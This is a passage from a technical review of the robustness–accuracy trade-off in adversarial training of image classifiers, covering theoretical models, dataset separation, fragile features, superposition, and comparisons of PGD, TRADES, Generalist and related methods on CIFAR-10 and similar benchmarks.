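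Adversarial training would find this solution by itself, because any non-zero weight on an unused coordinate lowers the worst-case margin and has no other effect. Its training examples would be almost entirely off-manifold, yet clean accuracy would stay at 100%.

### When the extra coordinates carry a weak signal

The result changes if the other coordinates say something about the label. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, define such a distribution. The label $y$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the input is

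$$x_1 = \begin{cases} y & \text{with probability } p\\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p \end{cases} \qquad x_2,\dots,x_{d+1} \sim \mathcal N(\eta y, 1).$$

The first coordinate is a strong but imperfect signal of the label. Each of the other $d$ coordinates is Gaussian, with a mean shifted very slightly towards the label.

Take $p = 0.95$, $d = 10{,}000$ and $\eta = 0.03$. A single weak coordinate predicts the label correctly 51.2% of the time. The average of all 10,000 has mean $0.03y$ and standard deviation 0.01, so its sign is right 99.87% of the time, compared with 95% for the strong coordinate $x_1$. But an attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.06 can shift every weak coordinate by $-0.06y$. The average then has mean $-0.03y$, and its sign is right only 0.13% of the time. The same budget can't change the sign of $x_1$, so a classifier that uses only $x_1$ has 95% accuracy with or without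 the attack.

Tsipras and colleagues prove that no classifier can do much better than choose between these two. If a classifier has clean accuracy of at least $1-\delta$, its robust accuracy against a budget of $2\eta$ or more is at most

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta.$$

For $p = 0.95$ this bound is $19\delta$, so a classifier with 99% clean accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% clean accuracy has at most 76%.

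The factor of 19 arises because the attacker can make one group of inputs indistinguishable from another. In 5% of clean inputs, $x_1$ is wrong and the weak coordinates are right. In the other 95%, $x_1$ is right, but an attacker can make the weak coordinates look as if they came from the opposite class. The attacked inputs then have exactly the same distribution as clean inputs of the opposite class in which $x_1$ is wrong. The classifier must rely on the weak coordinates to get those clean inputs right and on $x_1$ to get the attacked ones right, so it is right on the attacked inputs only as often as it is wrong on those clean ones. To reach 99% clean accuracy, it can be wrong on at most a fifth of the 5%, so it can be right on at most a fifth of the attacked 95%, which is 19%.

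Tsipras and colleagues found a similar pattern in linear classifiers trained on MNIST. The ordinary classifier gave weight even to pixels that correlate weakly with the label, while the adversarially trained one ignored pixels below a certain correlation. Ordinary training on only the well-correlated pixels also produced a robust classifier, and adding the weakly correlated pixels back raised clean accuracy but lowered robustness.

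In this distribution, the noise fills all of the weak coordinates, so an attack that changes only those coordinates always produces a possible input, yet robustness still reduces accuracy. In the linear example, nearly all of the attack was off-manifold, and robustness required no loss of accuracy. Leaving the manifold is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a trade-off. In both cases, the trade-off depends on whether the directions the attacker uses carry information about the label.

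### Whether the attack changes the true label

Stutz and colleagues object that the attacker in this model changes the true label. By their definition, the original label of an adversarial example must still be the most probable one under the data distribution. In their example with one weak coordinate, $x_1$ already favours the wrong class, and the attack makes the weak coordinate favour it too, so a classifier is right to change its answer.

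With the numbers above, the objection applies to almost every attacked input, including those in which $x_1$ is right. A correct $x_1$ favours the original label by odds of 19 to 1, or natural log-odds of 2.9. After the attack, the weak coordinates favour the other label by log-odds of 18 on average, with a standard deviation of 6. The other label is therefore more probable than the original in about 99.4% of these inputs.

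However, the definition rules out a forced trade-off for every data distribution, not only in this example. Under it, a perturbed input is adversarial only if the original label is still the most probable and the classifier chooses another. The Bayes classifier, the most accurate possible, always chooses the most probable label, so it has no adversarial examples, whatever the perturbation budget. Stutz and colleagues acknowledge that their argument depends on the definition. The definition also doesn't cover inputs with zero probability, because their most probable label is undefined. All strictly off-manifold examples are such inputs.

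The alternative is to let people decide the true label. If people see only $x_1$ (say, an animal's shape) and the weak coordinates are invisible texture, the attack doesn't change what the image shows, and the trade-off is real. People would be right 95% of the time, and the best classifier would be right more often. Tsipras and colleagues similarly suggest that networks, which sometimes beat people on real benchmarks, may do so by using brittle features that people ignore.

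The trade-off also depends heavily on the attacker's budget. A classifier that follows $x_1$ unless the weak average points the other way by more than 0.02 has a clean accuracy of 99.2%. Against a budget of 0.06, its robust accuracy is 15%, exactly the theorem's limit. Halving the budget to 0.03 raises robust accuracy to about 93% and removes most of the trade-off, because the attacker can then erase the weak signal but can't reverse it.

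### Splitting robust error into two parts

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, express the two accuracies as errors. Natural error $R_{\text{nat}}$ is the share of clean inputs that the classifier gets wrong, and robust error $R_{\text{rob}}$ is the share for which some allowed perturbation produces a wrong answer. Leaving the input unchanged is an allowed perturbation, so every natural error is also a robust error. In every remaining robust error, the classifier is right on the clean input and wrong somewhere within distance $\varepsilon$, so the decision boundary must pass between the two points. The share of inputs in this position is the boundary error $R_{\text{bdy}}$. No input belongs to both groups, so

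$$R_{\text{rob}} = R_{\text{nat}} + R_{\text{bdy}}.$$

The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues had a natural error of 12.7% and a measured boundary error of 41.5% under a twenty-step attack. Their ordinary network had a natural error of 4.8%, and its robust accuracy was near zero, so its boundary error would be about 95%. Adversarial training cut the boundary error by more than half and raised the natural error by 7.9 points.

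The identity holds for any classifier and doesn't imply a trade-off. In the linear example, boundary error fell from 100% to zero while natural error stayed at zero. To show that natural and boundary error can conflict, Zhang and colleagues divide the interval from 0 to 1 into stripes of width $\varepsilon$ with alternating labels. The Bayes classifier has no natural error, but every point lies within $\varepsilon$ of a stripe with the opposite label, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that always predicts +1 has a natural error of 50% and no boundary error, so its robust error is only 50%. The errors conflict because the classes touch, which again lets the attacker change the true label. Their TRADES training loss puts an adjustable weight on a stand-in for the boundary error.

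### Four places a cost can come from

A drop in clean accuracy after adversarial training could have several origins, which call for different remedies. Let $C(f)$ be the clean accuracy of a classifier $f$, and consider five classifiers:

- $f_B$, the Bayes classifier;
- $f_R$, the most robust classifier of any kind for the data distribution;
- $f_H$, the most robust classifier that the chosen network can represent;
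- $f_n$, the one that minimises the adversarial loss on $n$ training examples;
- $\hat f$, the one that training actually produces.

Then

$$C(f_B) - C(\hat f) = \underbrace{C(f_B)-C(f_R)}_{\text{distribution}} + \underbrace{C(f_R)-C(f_H)}_{\text{model class}} + \underbrace{C(f_H)-C(f_n)}_{\text{sample}} + \underbrace{C(f_n)-C(\hat f)}_{\text{optimisation}}.$$

(Individual terms can be negative, and an ordinary network also falls short of $f_B$, so only part of this total is the price of robustness.)

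In the model of Tsipras and colleagues, the trade-off comes from the data distribution. With the numbers above, the Bayes classifier is right 99.95% of the time and the most robust classifier 95%, and no amount of data or computing power would close that gap. In the concentric circles of Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, the trade-off can come from the model class, because a robust boundary needs more straight segments than an accurate one, and a small network may have too few however much data it is trained on. Optimisation can also cause a trade-off. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues cite a construction by Bubeck and colleagues in which finding a robust and accurate classifier takes far more computation than finding an accurate one.

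### How far apart the classes are

If the classes are far enough apart, the distribution does not force a trade-off between robustness and accuracy. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, call a distribution $r$-separated when any two inputs from different classes are at least $2r$ apart. They prove that this is enough by using a classifier that gives each input the class of the nearest input the distribution can produce. An input perturbed by less than $r$ is still less than $r$ from its own class and, by the triangle inequality, more than $r$ from every other class. The classifier therefore labels every input correctly, with or without such a perturbation.

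They then measured ℓ∞ distances between images of different classes in four datasets. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet uses a subset of the ImageNet classes.

| Quantity | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual budget | 0.1 | 0.031 | 0.031 | 0.005 |
| Smallest distance between training images | 0.737 | 0.212 | 0.094 | 0.180 |
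| Smallest distance from a test image to a training image | 0.812 | 0.220 | 0.110 | 0.224 |

Every distance is more than twice the budget, excluding a handful of duplicates and very noisy images in the last two datasets. Some of these budgets are small, but the distances also exceed twice the larger budgets used elsewhere. Mądry and colleagues used 0.3 for MNIST, and RobustBench uses 4/255, or about 0.016, for ImageNet. Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off comes from current training methods and isn't intrinsic to these image datasets.

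The theorem is sound, but the measurements are weak support for applying it, because it requires separation between all possible images and the measurements cover only those in the datasets. This difference matters a great deal in ℓ∞, where two images are far apart if even one of their thousands of values differs substantially. The model of Tsipras and colleagues would pass the same test. In 50,000 samples from it with the numbers used above, the smallest distance between the classes would be about 4.4, more than 70 times the budget of 0.06. Yet their theorem proves that no classifier is both accurate and robust on that distribution.

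Yang and colleagues say that this distribution is not $r$-separated, because Gaussian noise is unbounded and the first coordinate is sometimes wrong. Any sample one could collect, however, would be $r$-separated. They also acknowledge that their measurements don't guarantee perfect accuracy and robustness on the whole distribution. The measurements show that some function labels every image in these datasets correctly and robustly, but not whether a network could learn such a function from the training images alone.

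### Costs that come from limited data

In the networks that Yang and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10, much of the accuracy loss that accompanied robustness arose in generalizing from training images to test images. Their adversarially trained network correctly classified 99.84% of clean training images and about 93% of attacked ones, compared with 83.51% of clean test images and 43.51% of attacked ones. An ordinary network correctly classified 100% of clean training images and 93.81% of clean test images. The adversarially trained network's clean accuracy was therefore 0.16 points lower on training images and 10.3 points lower on test images.

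The network was evidently large enough, and the optimiser good enough, to fit the training set almost perfectly under attack. This doesn't fully rule out the model class as a cause, because a network can memorise 50,000 images without being able to represent a rule that is robust on all images. It does suggest that better generalisation could help. Yang and colleagues tried dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. On SVHN, it raised the clean accuracy of adversarial training from 91.68% to 93.05% and its accuracy under a ten-step attack from 54.17% to 57.90%. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy rose from 83.51% to 85.20%, but accuracy under attack fell from 43.51% to 43.07%.

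Adding correctly labelled examples can make a model worse on clean data. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) shows how this happens in linear regression, where the task is to predict a number. Suppose the true rule is $\theta^* = (1, 0, 1)$, so the correct output for an input $x$ is $x_1 + x_3$. The only training point is $(0, 0, 1)$, with output 1. Many rules fit this point, and the learner picks the one with the smallest norm, $(0, 0, 1)$.

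Adding the point $(1, 1, 0)$, whose correct output is also 1, requires the learner to satisfy $\theta_1 + \theta_2 = 1$ as well. The smallest rule that does so is $(0.5, 0.5, 1)$. The error in the first coordinate has fallen from 1 to 0.5, but the second coordinate, which was correct, is now wrong by 0.5. If the data have mean square $\lambda_1$ in the first coordinate and $\lambda_2$ in the second, and the coordinates are uncorrelated, the expected squared error goes from $\lambda_1$ to $0.25(\lambda_1 + \lambda_2)$. With $\lambda_1 = 1$ and $\lambda_2 = 10$, it rises from 1 to 2.75.

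If $\lambda_1 = 0$, the example becomes an off-manifold one, because the data never vary in the first coordinate and the added point lies partly off the manifold. The original rule made no errors on the data, and the new one has an expected squared error of $0.25\lambda_2$. If the added point had been $(1, 0, 0)$, which lies entirely in the unused direction, the learner would have found the true rule. Raghunathan and colleagues prove more generally that a single extra point can't raise the clean error if it lies along one of the principal directions of the data. The error in this example arises because the added point mixes a normal direction with a tangent one, and its output doesn't determine how much each contributes. Measured adversarial perturbations are also mixtures, mostly normal with a smaller tangent part, though a deep network needn't resolve the ambiguity as this learner does.

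More data removes the problem, because the learner recovers the true rule once the training points and extra points span the whole space. *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (2019) gives an earlier version in which the true function is a staircase. A straight line through a few points fits the staircase fairly well. Robustness requires the fitted curve to be flat around each training point, which makes it swing away from the staircase where data are scarce. With more points, the gap between the robust and ordinary fits shrinks.

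Raghunathan and colleagues found the same trend on CIFAR-10, where the gap in clean error between adversarial and ordinary training narrowed as the training set grew. They take this to suggest that the trade-off could vanish with infinite data, and they point to people as proof that a robust and accurate classifier exists. But Tsipras and colleagues saw adversarial training help clean accuracy when data were few, especially on MNIST, and hurt it as data grew. Both trends can be right. According to Raghunathan and colleagues, Min and colleagues (2020) analysed a model in which, under weak attacks, the gap first grows with the number of samples and then shrinks to nothing. Under strong attacks, the gap persists even with infinite data. A narrowing gap is therefore good evidence that at least part of the trade-off comes from limited data, but it doesn't show that the gap would close completely.

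Robust self-training uses unlabelled images to reduce the clean accuracy lost in adversarial training. An ordinarily trained network labels these images, and a second network then trains on all the images, labelled and newly labelled, with both clean and adversarial losses. In noiseless linear regression with unlimited unlabelled data, this provably never raises the clean error above that of ordinary training. On CIFAR-10 with 500,000 unlabelled images, it raised the clean accuracy of PGD adversarial training from 87.3% to 91.8% and its accuracy under a 20-step attack from 45.8% to 58.5%. An ordinary network that used the same unlabelled images reached 96.4% clean accuracy, so the unlabelled images narrowed the gap in clean accuracy between ordinary and adversarial training from 7.9 points to 4.6.

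### Features that are predictive but fragile

The weak coordinates in the model of Tsipras and colleagues are an invention, and the argument applies to photographs only if photographs contain something similar. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that they do. They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an input into a number. With labels of ±1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label on average, $\mathbb E[y f(x)] > 0$. It is robustly useful if the correlation survives the worst allowed perturbation:

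$$\mathbb E\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta} y f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma \quad\text{for some } \gamma > 0.$$

Here $\Delta$ is the set of allowed perturbations. The average of the weak coordinates is useful but not robustly useful, because an attack with $\varepsilon = 2\eta$ changes its correlation from $\eta$ to $-\eta$. The 99 zero coordinates in the linear example are not useful at all.

To test for such features in real images, Ilyas and colleagues chose a random target class for each training image, perturbed the image slightly until an ordinary network assigned it to that class, and changed its label to match. A picture of a dog perturbed slightly towards "cat" was now labelled "cat", so the whole dataset looked mislabelled to a person. They trained a new network on this dataset and tested it on ordinary images with their correct labels. In a harder version, the target depended on the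 original class, so that all dogs, for example, received the same wrong label. A network that learned to classify images by their visible content would then do worse than chance on the test images, because that content consistently predicted the wrong label in training.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 test accuracy | Restricted ImageNet test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
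| Perturbed towards a random class and relabelled | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed towards a fixed wrong class and relabelled | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Chance accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 10%. Ilyas and colleagues note that with random targets, a little of the accuracy could come from visible features that the perturbation strengthened slightly. Fixed targets rule this out, because the visible features then lead to the wrong class.

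Leftover weights that training never changes can't fully explain the result. If the perturbations used only directions in which clean images never vary, the patterns the new network learned would be absent from the test images and couldn't help classify them. At least part of each pattern must therefore appear in ordinary images, even though the perturbations look like noise and make large angles with the estimated manifold. When adversarial training prevents a network from using such patterns, the network loses information that could help it classify images.

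Fragile features alone are enough for 63.3% accuracy, but we can't infer from this how much accuracy a classifier would lose without them, because robust features may supply much of the same information. Nor do useful fragile features by themselves imply a trade-off. Ilyas and colleagues describe a distribution that has such features but also allows a perfectly accurate and robust classifier, which adversarial training finds and ordinary training misses.

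### Perturbations without class information

Ilyas and colleagues don't claim that every adversarial example works through predictive features, and they mention counterexamples that Nakkiran constructed. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) set out to measure how common the exceptions are. They call an adversarial example that doesn't add or remove predictive features an "adversarial bug".

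The measurement uses four other networks with the same architecture and training procedure but different random starting weights. Such networks tend to learn similar features, so a perturbation that changes a predictive feature should also change their answers, while one that exploits a flaw in a single network's weights should not. The score is how much the attack changes the four networks' average output, scaled so that 1 is the typical difference in output between clean images of the two classes. Values near 0 indicate a bug.

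They repeated the relabelling experiment to check this interpretation. With ordinary adversarial examples, the new network reached 62.0% accuracy for random targets and 33.4% for fixed ones. With perturbations designed not to affect the other four networks, it reached 11.3% and 7.8%, which is about chance. These non-transferring perturbations were also easy to disrupt. After small random crops, rotations and colour changes, 85.7% of the images carrying them returned to their original label, while 95.1% of ordinary adversarial examples kept their target label.

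The next table gives the share of successful attacks on CIFAR-10 networks that scored below 0.10.

| Budget | Ordinary network | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% | – |
| 3/255 | 39.6% | – |
| 5/255 | 14.5% | 42.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% | 36.6% |
| 16/255 | – | 24.5% |
| 32/255 | – | 3.5% |

At the usual budget of 8/255, nearly all successful attacks on the ordinary network changed features that the other networks also used, so fixing only the bugs would do little for robustness at that budget. Sharpness-aware minimisation, which seeks weights whose loss stays low when the weights change slightly, seems to fix mainly the bugs. Crawford and colleagues found that it raised accuracy under a 1/255 attack from 66.5% to 79.1% and made bugs much rarer, but accuracy at 8/255 stayed below 1%. The average ℓ∞ perturbation needed to change a predictive feature was 0.013 with or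 without it, compared with 0.051 after adversarial training. They cite earlier work in which the method gave some robustness to small attacks with no drop in clean accuracy.

This is what one would expect if robustness to informative perturbations reduces accuracy and robustness to uninformative ones does not. The evidence is indirect, because a perturbation that fools several similar networks may exploit a quirk they share rather than a feature that predicts the label. Crawford and colleagues also did not measure distance from the data manifold, so "bugs" cannot be equated with off-manifold examples. An off-manifold example can carry class information if it exaggerates a faint pattern that real images contain.

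Researchers also disagree about whether fragile features belong to the data at all. Ilyas and colleagues built a "robustified" training set containing mainly the features that an adversarially trained network uses, and ordinary training on it gave some robustness. But when Crawford and colleagues replicated this, the resulting network kept only 2.0% accuracy at 8/255, compared with 61.6% for the adversarially trained one. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023), which re-examines the theory across other kinds of training such as self-supervised learning, took a similar gap to mean that robust features alone are not enough for a robust network. Crawford and colleagues found instead that most successful attacks on their network at 8/255 again changed predictive features. They conclude that ordinary training had rebuilt fragile features from the robustified images, so a dataset doesn't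 determine which features a network learns.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, attribute the fragility to superposition in the network's internal representations. A layer in superposition represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features' directions can't all be perpendicular. Suppose that one feature's direction overlaps with 50 others by 0.05 each. Activating one of the others by 0.1 adds only 0.005 to the first feature, but activating all 50 adds 0.25. Ordinary images rarely cause such a build-up because they activate few features at once, but an attacker can cause one deliberately.

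In small models that compress 100 features into 20 units, Gorton and Lewis found that more superposition generally made the models easier to attack, and that adversarial training reduced superposition. They could not control superposition in a real network. In ResNet18, an image classifier, they used a sparse autoencoder's ability to rebuild the network's internal activity from a few active features as a proxy. The activity of more robust versions was easier to rebuild. This is consistent with less superposition, but it would also happen if adversarial training had made the network discard fragile features, leaving fewer to represent.

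If robustness requires less superposition, a network of fixed size can hold fewer features after adversarial training. Gorton and Lewis suggest that this is why clean accuracy falls. The loss would then come from the model class, so a wider network should lose less accuracy than a narrow one trained on the same images with the same budget. Gorton and Lewis didn't test this prediction.

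## How perturbation size and loss function set the balance in adversarial training

Most forms of adversarial training have a setting that trades clean accuracy for robust accuracy. The simplest is the perturbation budget used during training. A smaller budget gives higher clean accuracy and less robustness, so a new method with higher clean accuracy than PGD training may offer nothing that PGD training with a smaller budget wouldn't. Checking this requires comparing trade-off curves, which show the pairs of clean and robust accuracy that each method reaches as its settings vary.

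### The trade-off curve test

*Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (Hou and Liu, 2026) provides such a curve for PGD training. Hou and Liu trained five ResNet-18 models on CIFAR-10, each with a different perturbation budget, and attacked each model at several strengths. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Training budget | Clean | PGD, 2/255 | PGD, 8/255 | AutoAttack, 8/255 |
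|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 95.09 | 8.94 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 1/255 | 93.09 | 76.80 | 20.50 | 7.12 |
| 2/255 | 91.11 | 79.28 | 28.68 | 17.95 |
| 4/255 | 88.51 | 78.61 | 36.57 | 26.78 |
| 8/255 | 84.07 | 75.82 | 43.10 | 31.29 |

A method improves on PGD training only if its result lies above the straight line between neighbouring points on the PGD curve. For each input, a system could toss a fair coin and answer with either the 4/255 or the 8/255 network from the table. Its expected clean accuracy would be 86.3%. If the attacker had to choose the perturbation before the toss, its expected robust accuracy would be at least the average of the two networks' robust accuracies, 29.0%. A new method with 86% clean accuracy and 29% accuracy under AutoAttack would therefore be no improvement, even though it gains two points of clean accuracy over the 8/255 network with a modest loss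 of robustness.

The comparison also requires both methods to use the same training data, augmentation, network and attack. Three recent papers trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with PGD at 8/255. Hou and Liu's network reached 84.07% clean accuracy and 31.29% under AutoAttack. The network in *Robust Alignment* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) reached 82.92% and 46.74%, and the one in *Generalist++* (Wang, Mo and colleagues, 2025) reached 84.32% and 44.37%. The papers differ in training length and weight decay, and Wang, Ye and colleagues kept the checkpoint with the highest accuracy under PGD. This choice can matter a lot, because robust accuracy on test images often drops sharply late in training. The 15-point range in AutoAttack accuracy is larger than nearly any improvement these papers claim, so comparing results from different papers is weak evidence that one method is better.

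Single scores can't replace the curve either. Wang, Ye and colleagues rank methods on CIFAR-100 by the mean of clean accuracy and AutoAttack accuracy. Their own method scores 42.09 and the lowest-ranked defence scores 37.99. Hou and Liu's ordinary CIFAR-100 network, with 75.42% clean accuracy and practically no robustness, would score 37.7. (Wang, Ye and colleagues also use a harmonic mean in another comparison, which would give this network a score near zero.)

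### The training budget

Training with budget $\varepsilon$ is meant to keep the decision boundary at least $\varepsilon$ away from every training image. In Hou and Liu's results, each point of robustness gained at larger budgets comes with a greater loss of clean accuracy. Raising the training budget from 2/255 to 4/255 lowers clean accuracy by 2.60 points and raises accuracy under AutoAttack by 8.83 points. Going from 4/255 to 8/255 lowers clean accuracy by 4.44 points and raises accuracy under AutoAttack by only 4.51.

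A large training budget can also reduce accuracy under small attacks. Under an attack of size 2/255, the network trained with a budget of 8/255 is 3.46 points less accurate than the one trained with 2/255. The gap comes entirely from its lower clean accuracy. Of the images each network classifies correctly without an attack, the 8/255 network gets 90% right under this attack and the 2/255 network gets 87%.

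Gorton and Lewis's superposition account implies that wider networks should lose less accuracy. Hou and Liu's experiments offer weak support at best. On CIFAR-10, training at 8/255 lowered clean accuracy by 11.0 points for ResNet-18 and by 9.0 for the much wider WideResNet-28-10. The wider network also lost less on CIFAR-100 (18.1 points against 19.8), but it lost more on Tiny-ImageNet (10.0 against 8.9). The two networks also differ in depth, so width may not explain the differences.

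A fixed perturbation size causes a separate problem when training uses only one attack step to save time. Robust accuracy under PGD can suddenly collapse to nearly zero, while accuracy under the single-step attack rises, sometimes above clean accuracy. *SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) traces this partly to the fixed perturbation size. After such a collapse, a network trained at 8/255 was accurate under a single step of 6/255 but not under one of 2/255. The network had learned to lower the loss at the distance where its training examples lay, but the decision boundary had curved around a region between those examples and the clean inputs, where the network misclassified points.

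Their remedy varies the step size according to how quickly the loss surface bends. Let $g$ be the gradient before the attack step, $g'$ the gradient after it, and $p$ the signs of $g$. The ratio

$$v = \frac{p\cdot g'}{\lVert g\rVert_1}$$

is 1 if the loss rises in a straight line and smaller if the rise flattens out. If the slope falls from 1 to $v$ over a step of length $\alpha_0$ and keeps falling at the same rate, the loss peaks at a distance of $\alpha_0/(1-v)$. SORA uses a running average of $v$ to set this distance as the largest step for the next batch, up to a cap, and then draws a random step for each colour value between zero and that maximum. With $v = 0.8$, the largest step is $5\alpha_0$. Teymourian and colleagues report that this prevented the collapse on a range of datasets and networks with the same settings throughout. PGD training is less prone to the collapse because its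 steps visit more of the allowed region.

### Training across a range of budgets

Hou and Liu trained a ResNet-18 with a perturbation budget drawn uniformly at random for each example. It reached 87.59% clean accuracy and 39.21% accuracy under PGD at 8/255. Linear interpolation between the networks trained at 4/255 and 8/255 gives 37.9% robust accuracy at the same clean accuracy. The random budget improves on this by about 1.3 points, a small gain from a single comparison.

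Their main proposal, the Threat Conditional Network, also takes the budget as an input. A small module uses it to rescale and shift the network's activations, so one set of weights can behave like a different network for each budget. They report 93.85% clean accuracy and 45.16% accuracy under PGD at 8/255, which would be far above the curve.

However, no single setting of the network achieves both figures. The clean accuracy comes from setting the network's input for expected perturbation size to zero, and the robust accuracy from setting it to 8/255, but someone who receives an image doesn't know whether it has been attacked. With this input fixed at zero, the network has 93.85% clean accuracy and 11.68% under PGD, about a point below the curve. With it fixed at 8/255, the network has 87.44% clean accuracy and 45.16% under PGD, seven points above the curve.

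AutoAttack reverses this last result. Accuracy at 8/255 falls to 25.28%, below the roughly 27.9% that the PGD curve gives at the same clean accuracy. Hou and Liu claim that their network matches or beats the best fixed-budget network under every attack, but in their AutoAttack results it does worse at 2/255 and above on both architectures. Most of its apparent advantage at 8/255 therefore seems to come from PGD missing perturbations that AutoAttack finds.

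### Mixing clean and attacked inputs

Another way to favour clean accuracy is to keep some clean images in training. The mixed loss is

$$(1-w)\,L(\theta, x, y) + w\,L(\theta, x+\delta, y),$$

where $w = 1$ gives PGD training, $w = 0$ gives ordinary training and $w = 1/2$ gives equal weight to both. The clean term rewards the network for putting an image on the correct side of the boundary, even if there is no room around it. An image close to another class can then contribute to clean accuracy without pushing the boundary far into that class.

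Hou and Liu varied the share of clean examples and divided the rest equally among four non-zero budgets. On WideResNet-28-10, raising the clean share from 20% to 50% increased clean accuracy from 94.19% to 94.91% and lowered accuracy under PGD at 8/255 from 48.27% to 43.71%. On ResNet-18, the same change raised clean accuracy from 92.08% to 93.62% and PGD accuracy slightly, from 43.45% to 44.23%. A clean share of about 43% gave higher accuracy than 50% on both measures. These networks were again given the size of each attack, so the clean and PGD accuracies come from two different settings of a network and don't form a single point on a trade-off curve.

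Wang, Mo and colleagues argue against training one network on both losses at once. Their method, Generalist, trains two networks with the same architecture, one on clean images and one on PGD examples. A third network's weights are a running average of the other two. At each step, its new weights are a weighted sum of its current weights (99.9%) and a mixture of theirs (0.1%). After 75 epochs, the averaged weights are periodically copied back to both networks, which keeps them close enough for averaging to work. Only the averaged network is used after training, so the final model is no larger than an ordinary one.

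The next table gives their CIFAR-10 results in per cent, with AutoAttack at 8/255. It also includes TRADES and early-stopped attacks, which are explained below.

| Training | ResNet-18, clean | ResNet-18, AutoAttack | WRN-32-10, clean | WRN-32-10, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 84.32 | 44.37 | 87.32 | 46.11 |
| Half clean, half PGD | 87.34 | 40.06 | 89.27 | 44.81 |
| TRADES, β = 1 | 87.88 | 40.32 | 87.20 | 49.81 |
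| Early-stopped attack | 87.72 | 43.14 | 89.65 | 44.73 |
| Generalist | 89.09 | 46.07 | 91.03 | 52.91 |

On ResNet-18, the half-clean loss lowers robust accuracy by 1.4 points for each point of clean accuracy it adds. On Hou and Liu's curve, reducing the perturbation budget from 8/255 to 4/255 lowers robust accuracy by about 1.0 point for each clean point gained. The half-clean loss may therefore be no better than a smaller budget, although the comparison is rough because the two figures come from different experiments.

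Generalist has higher clean and robust accuracy than PGD training on both networks, so it can't be just another point on the same trade-off curve. But it isn't clear how much of the gain comes from separating the two tasks, because a running average of weights often improves adversarial training by itself. In the results that Wang, Ye and colleagues compiled, PGD training with weight averaging reached 83.50% clean accuracy and 49.89% under AutoAttack on a similar network. A fairer baseline would be the half-clean loss with the same averaging and the same amount of computation. Generalist's gains were also much smaller on ImageNet with ResNet-50, at 1.46 points in clean accuracy and 0.92 points in robust accuracy. The robust gain amounts to 46 of the 5,000 test images.

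### The TRADES loss

TRADES, the method that Zhang and colleagues based on splitting robust error into natural and boundary error, replaces the loss on attacked images with a penalty for changing the answer:

$$L(\theta, x, y) + \beta \max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon} \mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\Vert\,p(x+\delta)\big).$$

Here $p(x)$ is the network's list of class probabilities, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two such lists are equal and grows as they become more different. Unlike the clean loss, the penalty doesn't use the true label, so it pushes the decision boundary away from an image even if the network misclassifies that image.

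The weight $\beta$ sets how much clean confidence the network should give up for consistency. Suppose there are two classes, and the network gives the correct one a probability of 0.9 on the clean image and 0.6 under attack. The clean loss is 0.105 and the divergence is 0.226. If the clean probability drops to 0.7 and the probability under attack stays at 0.6, the clean loss rises to 0.357 but the divergence falls to 0.022. With $\beta = 1$, the total loss is lower at a clean probability of 0.9 (0.33 against 0.38). With $\beta = 6$, it is much lower at 0.7 (0.49 against 1.46), even though the correct class is no more probable under attack.

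In Zhang and colleagues' example of alternating stripes, a weight $\beta$ near zero leads to the Bayes classifier, and a very large $\beta$ leads to the classifier that always predicts +1.

Experiments disagree on whether TRADES beats PGD training. Wang, Ye and colleagues found that, compared with PGD training, TRADES with $\beta = 6$ lowered a ResNet-18's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 82.92% to 79.67% and raised its AutoAttack accuracy from 46.74% to 47.62%. On CIFAR-100, TRADES was worse on both measures. Wang, Mo and colleagues found that TRADES with $\beta = 1$ gave 3.7 points more robust accuracy than PGD training on WRN-32-10 at almost the same clean accuracy, but on ResNet-18 it mostly raised one accuracy while lowering the other.

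A very small TRADES weight seems to be a poor way to favour clean accuracy. With a weight of 0.2, Hou and Liu's network reached 91.49% clean accuracy but only 3.31% under PGD at 8/255, whereas PGD training with a smaller budget gives about 27% at the same clean accuracy. A likely reason is that PGD training with a small budget still applies the full loss within a small ball around each image, while a weak penalty over a large ball may not move the boundary out of even the small one. At 1/255, the TRADES network was 62.74% accurate, only about 5 points above ordinary training (57.86%). According to Hou and Liu, Gowal and colleagues found in 2020 that PGD training can reach trade-offs comparable to TRADES's just by changing its budget.

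### Early-stopped attacks and individual budgets

A full-strength attack can push a training image far past the decision boundary, into a region where most nearby images belong to another class. Friendly adversarial training stops the attack soon after the network makes a mistake, so the training example lies just beyond the boundary, and learning from it moves the boundary outward a little. As the boundary moves away from an image, later attacks need larger perturbations to cross it, up to the maximum allowed size. Images that remain close to another class keep receiving small perturbations.

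In experiments by Wang, Mo and colleagues, early stopping gave 0.4 points more clean accuracy and 3.1 points more robust accuracy than the half-clean loss on ResNet-18. On the wider network, the two performed almost equally. Early stopping may therefore do more than set a different balance between accuracy and robustness, but testing this properly would require the whole PGD curve under the same training conditions.

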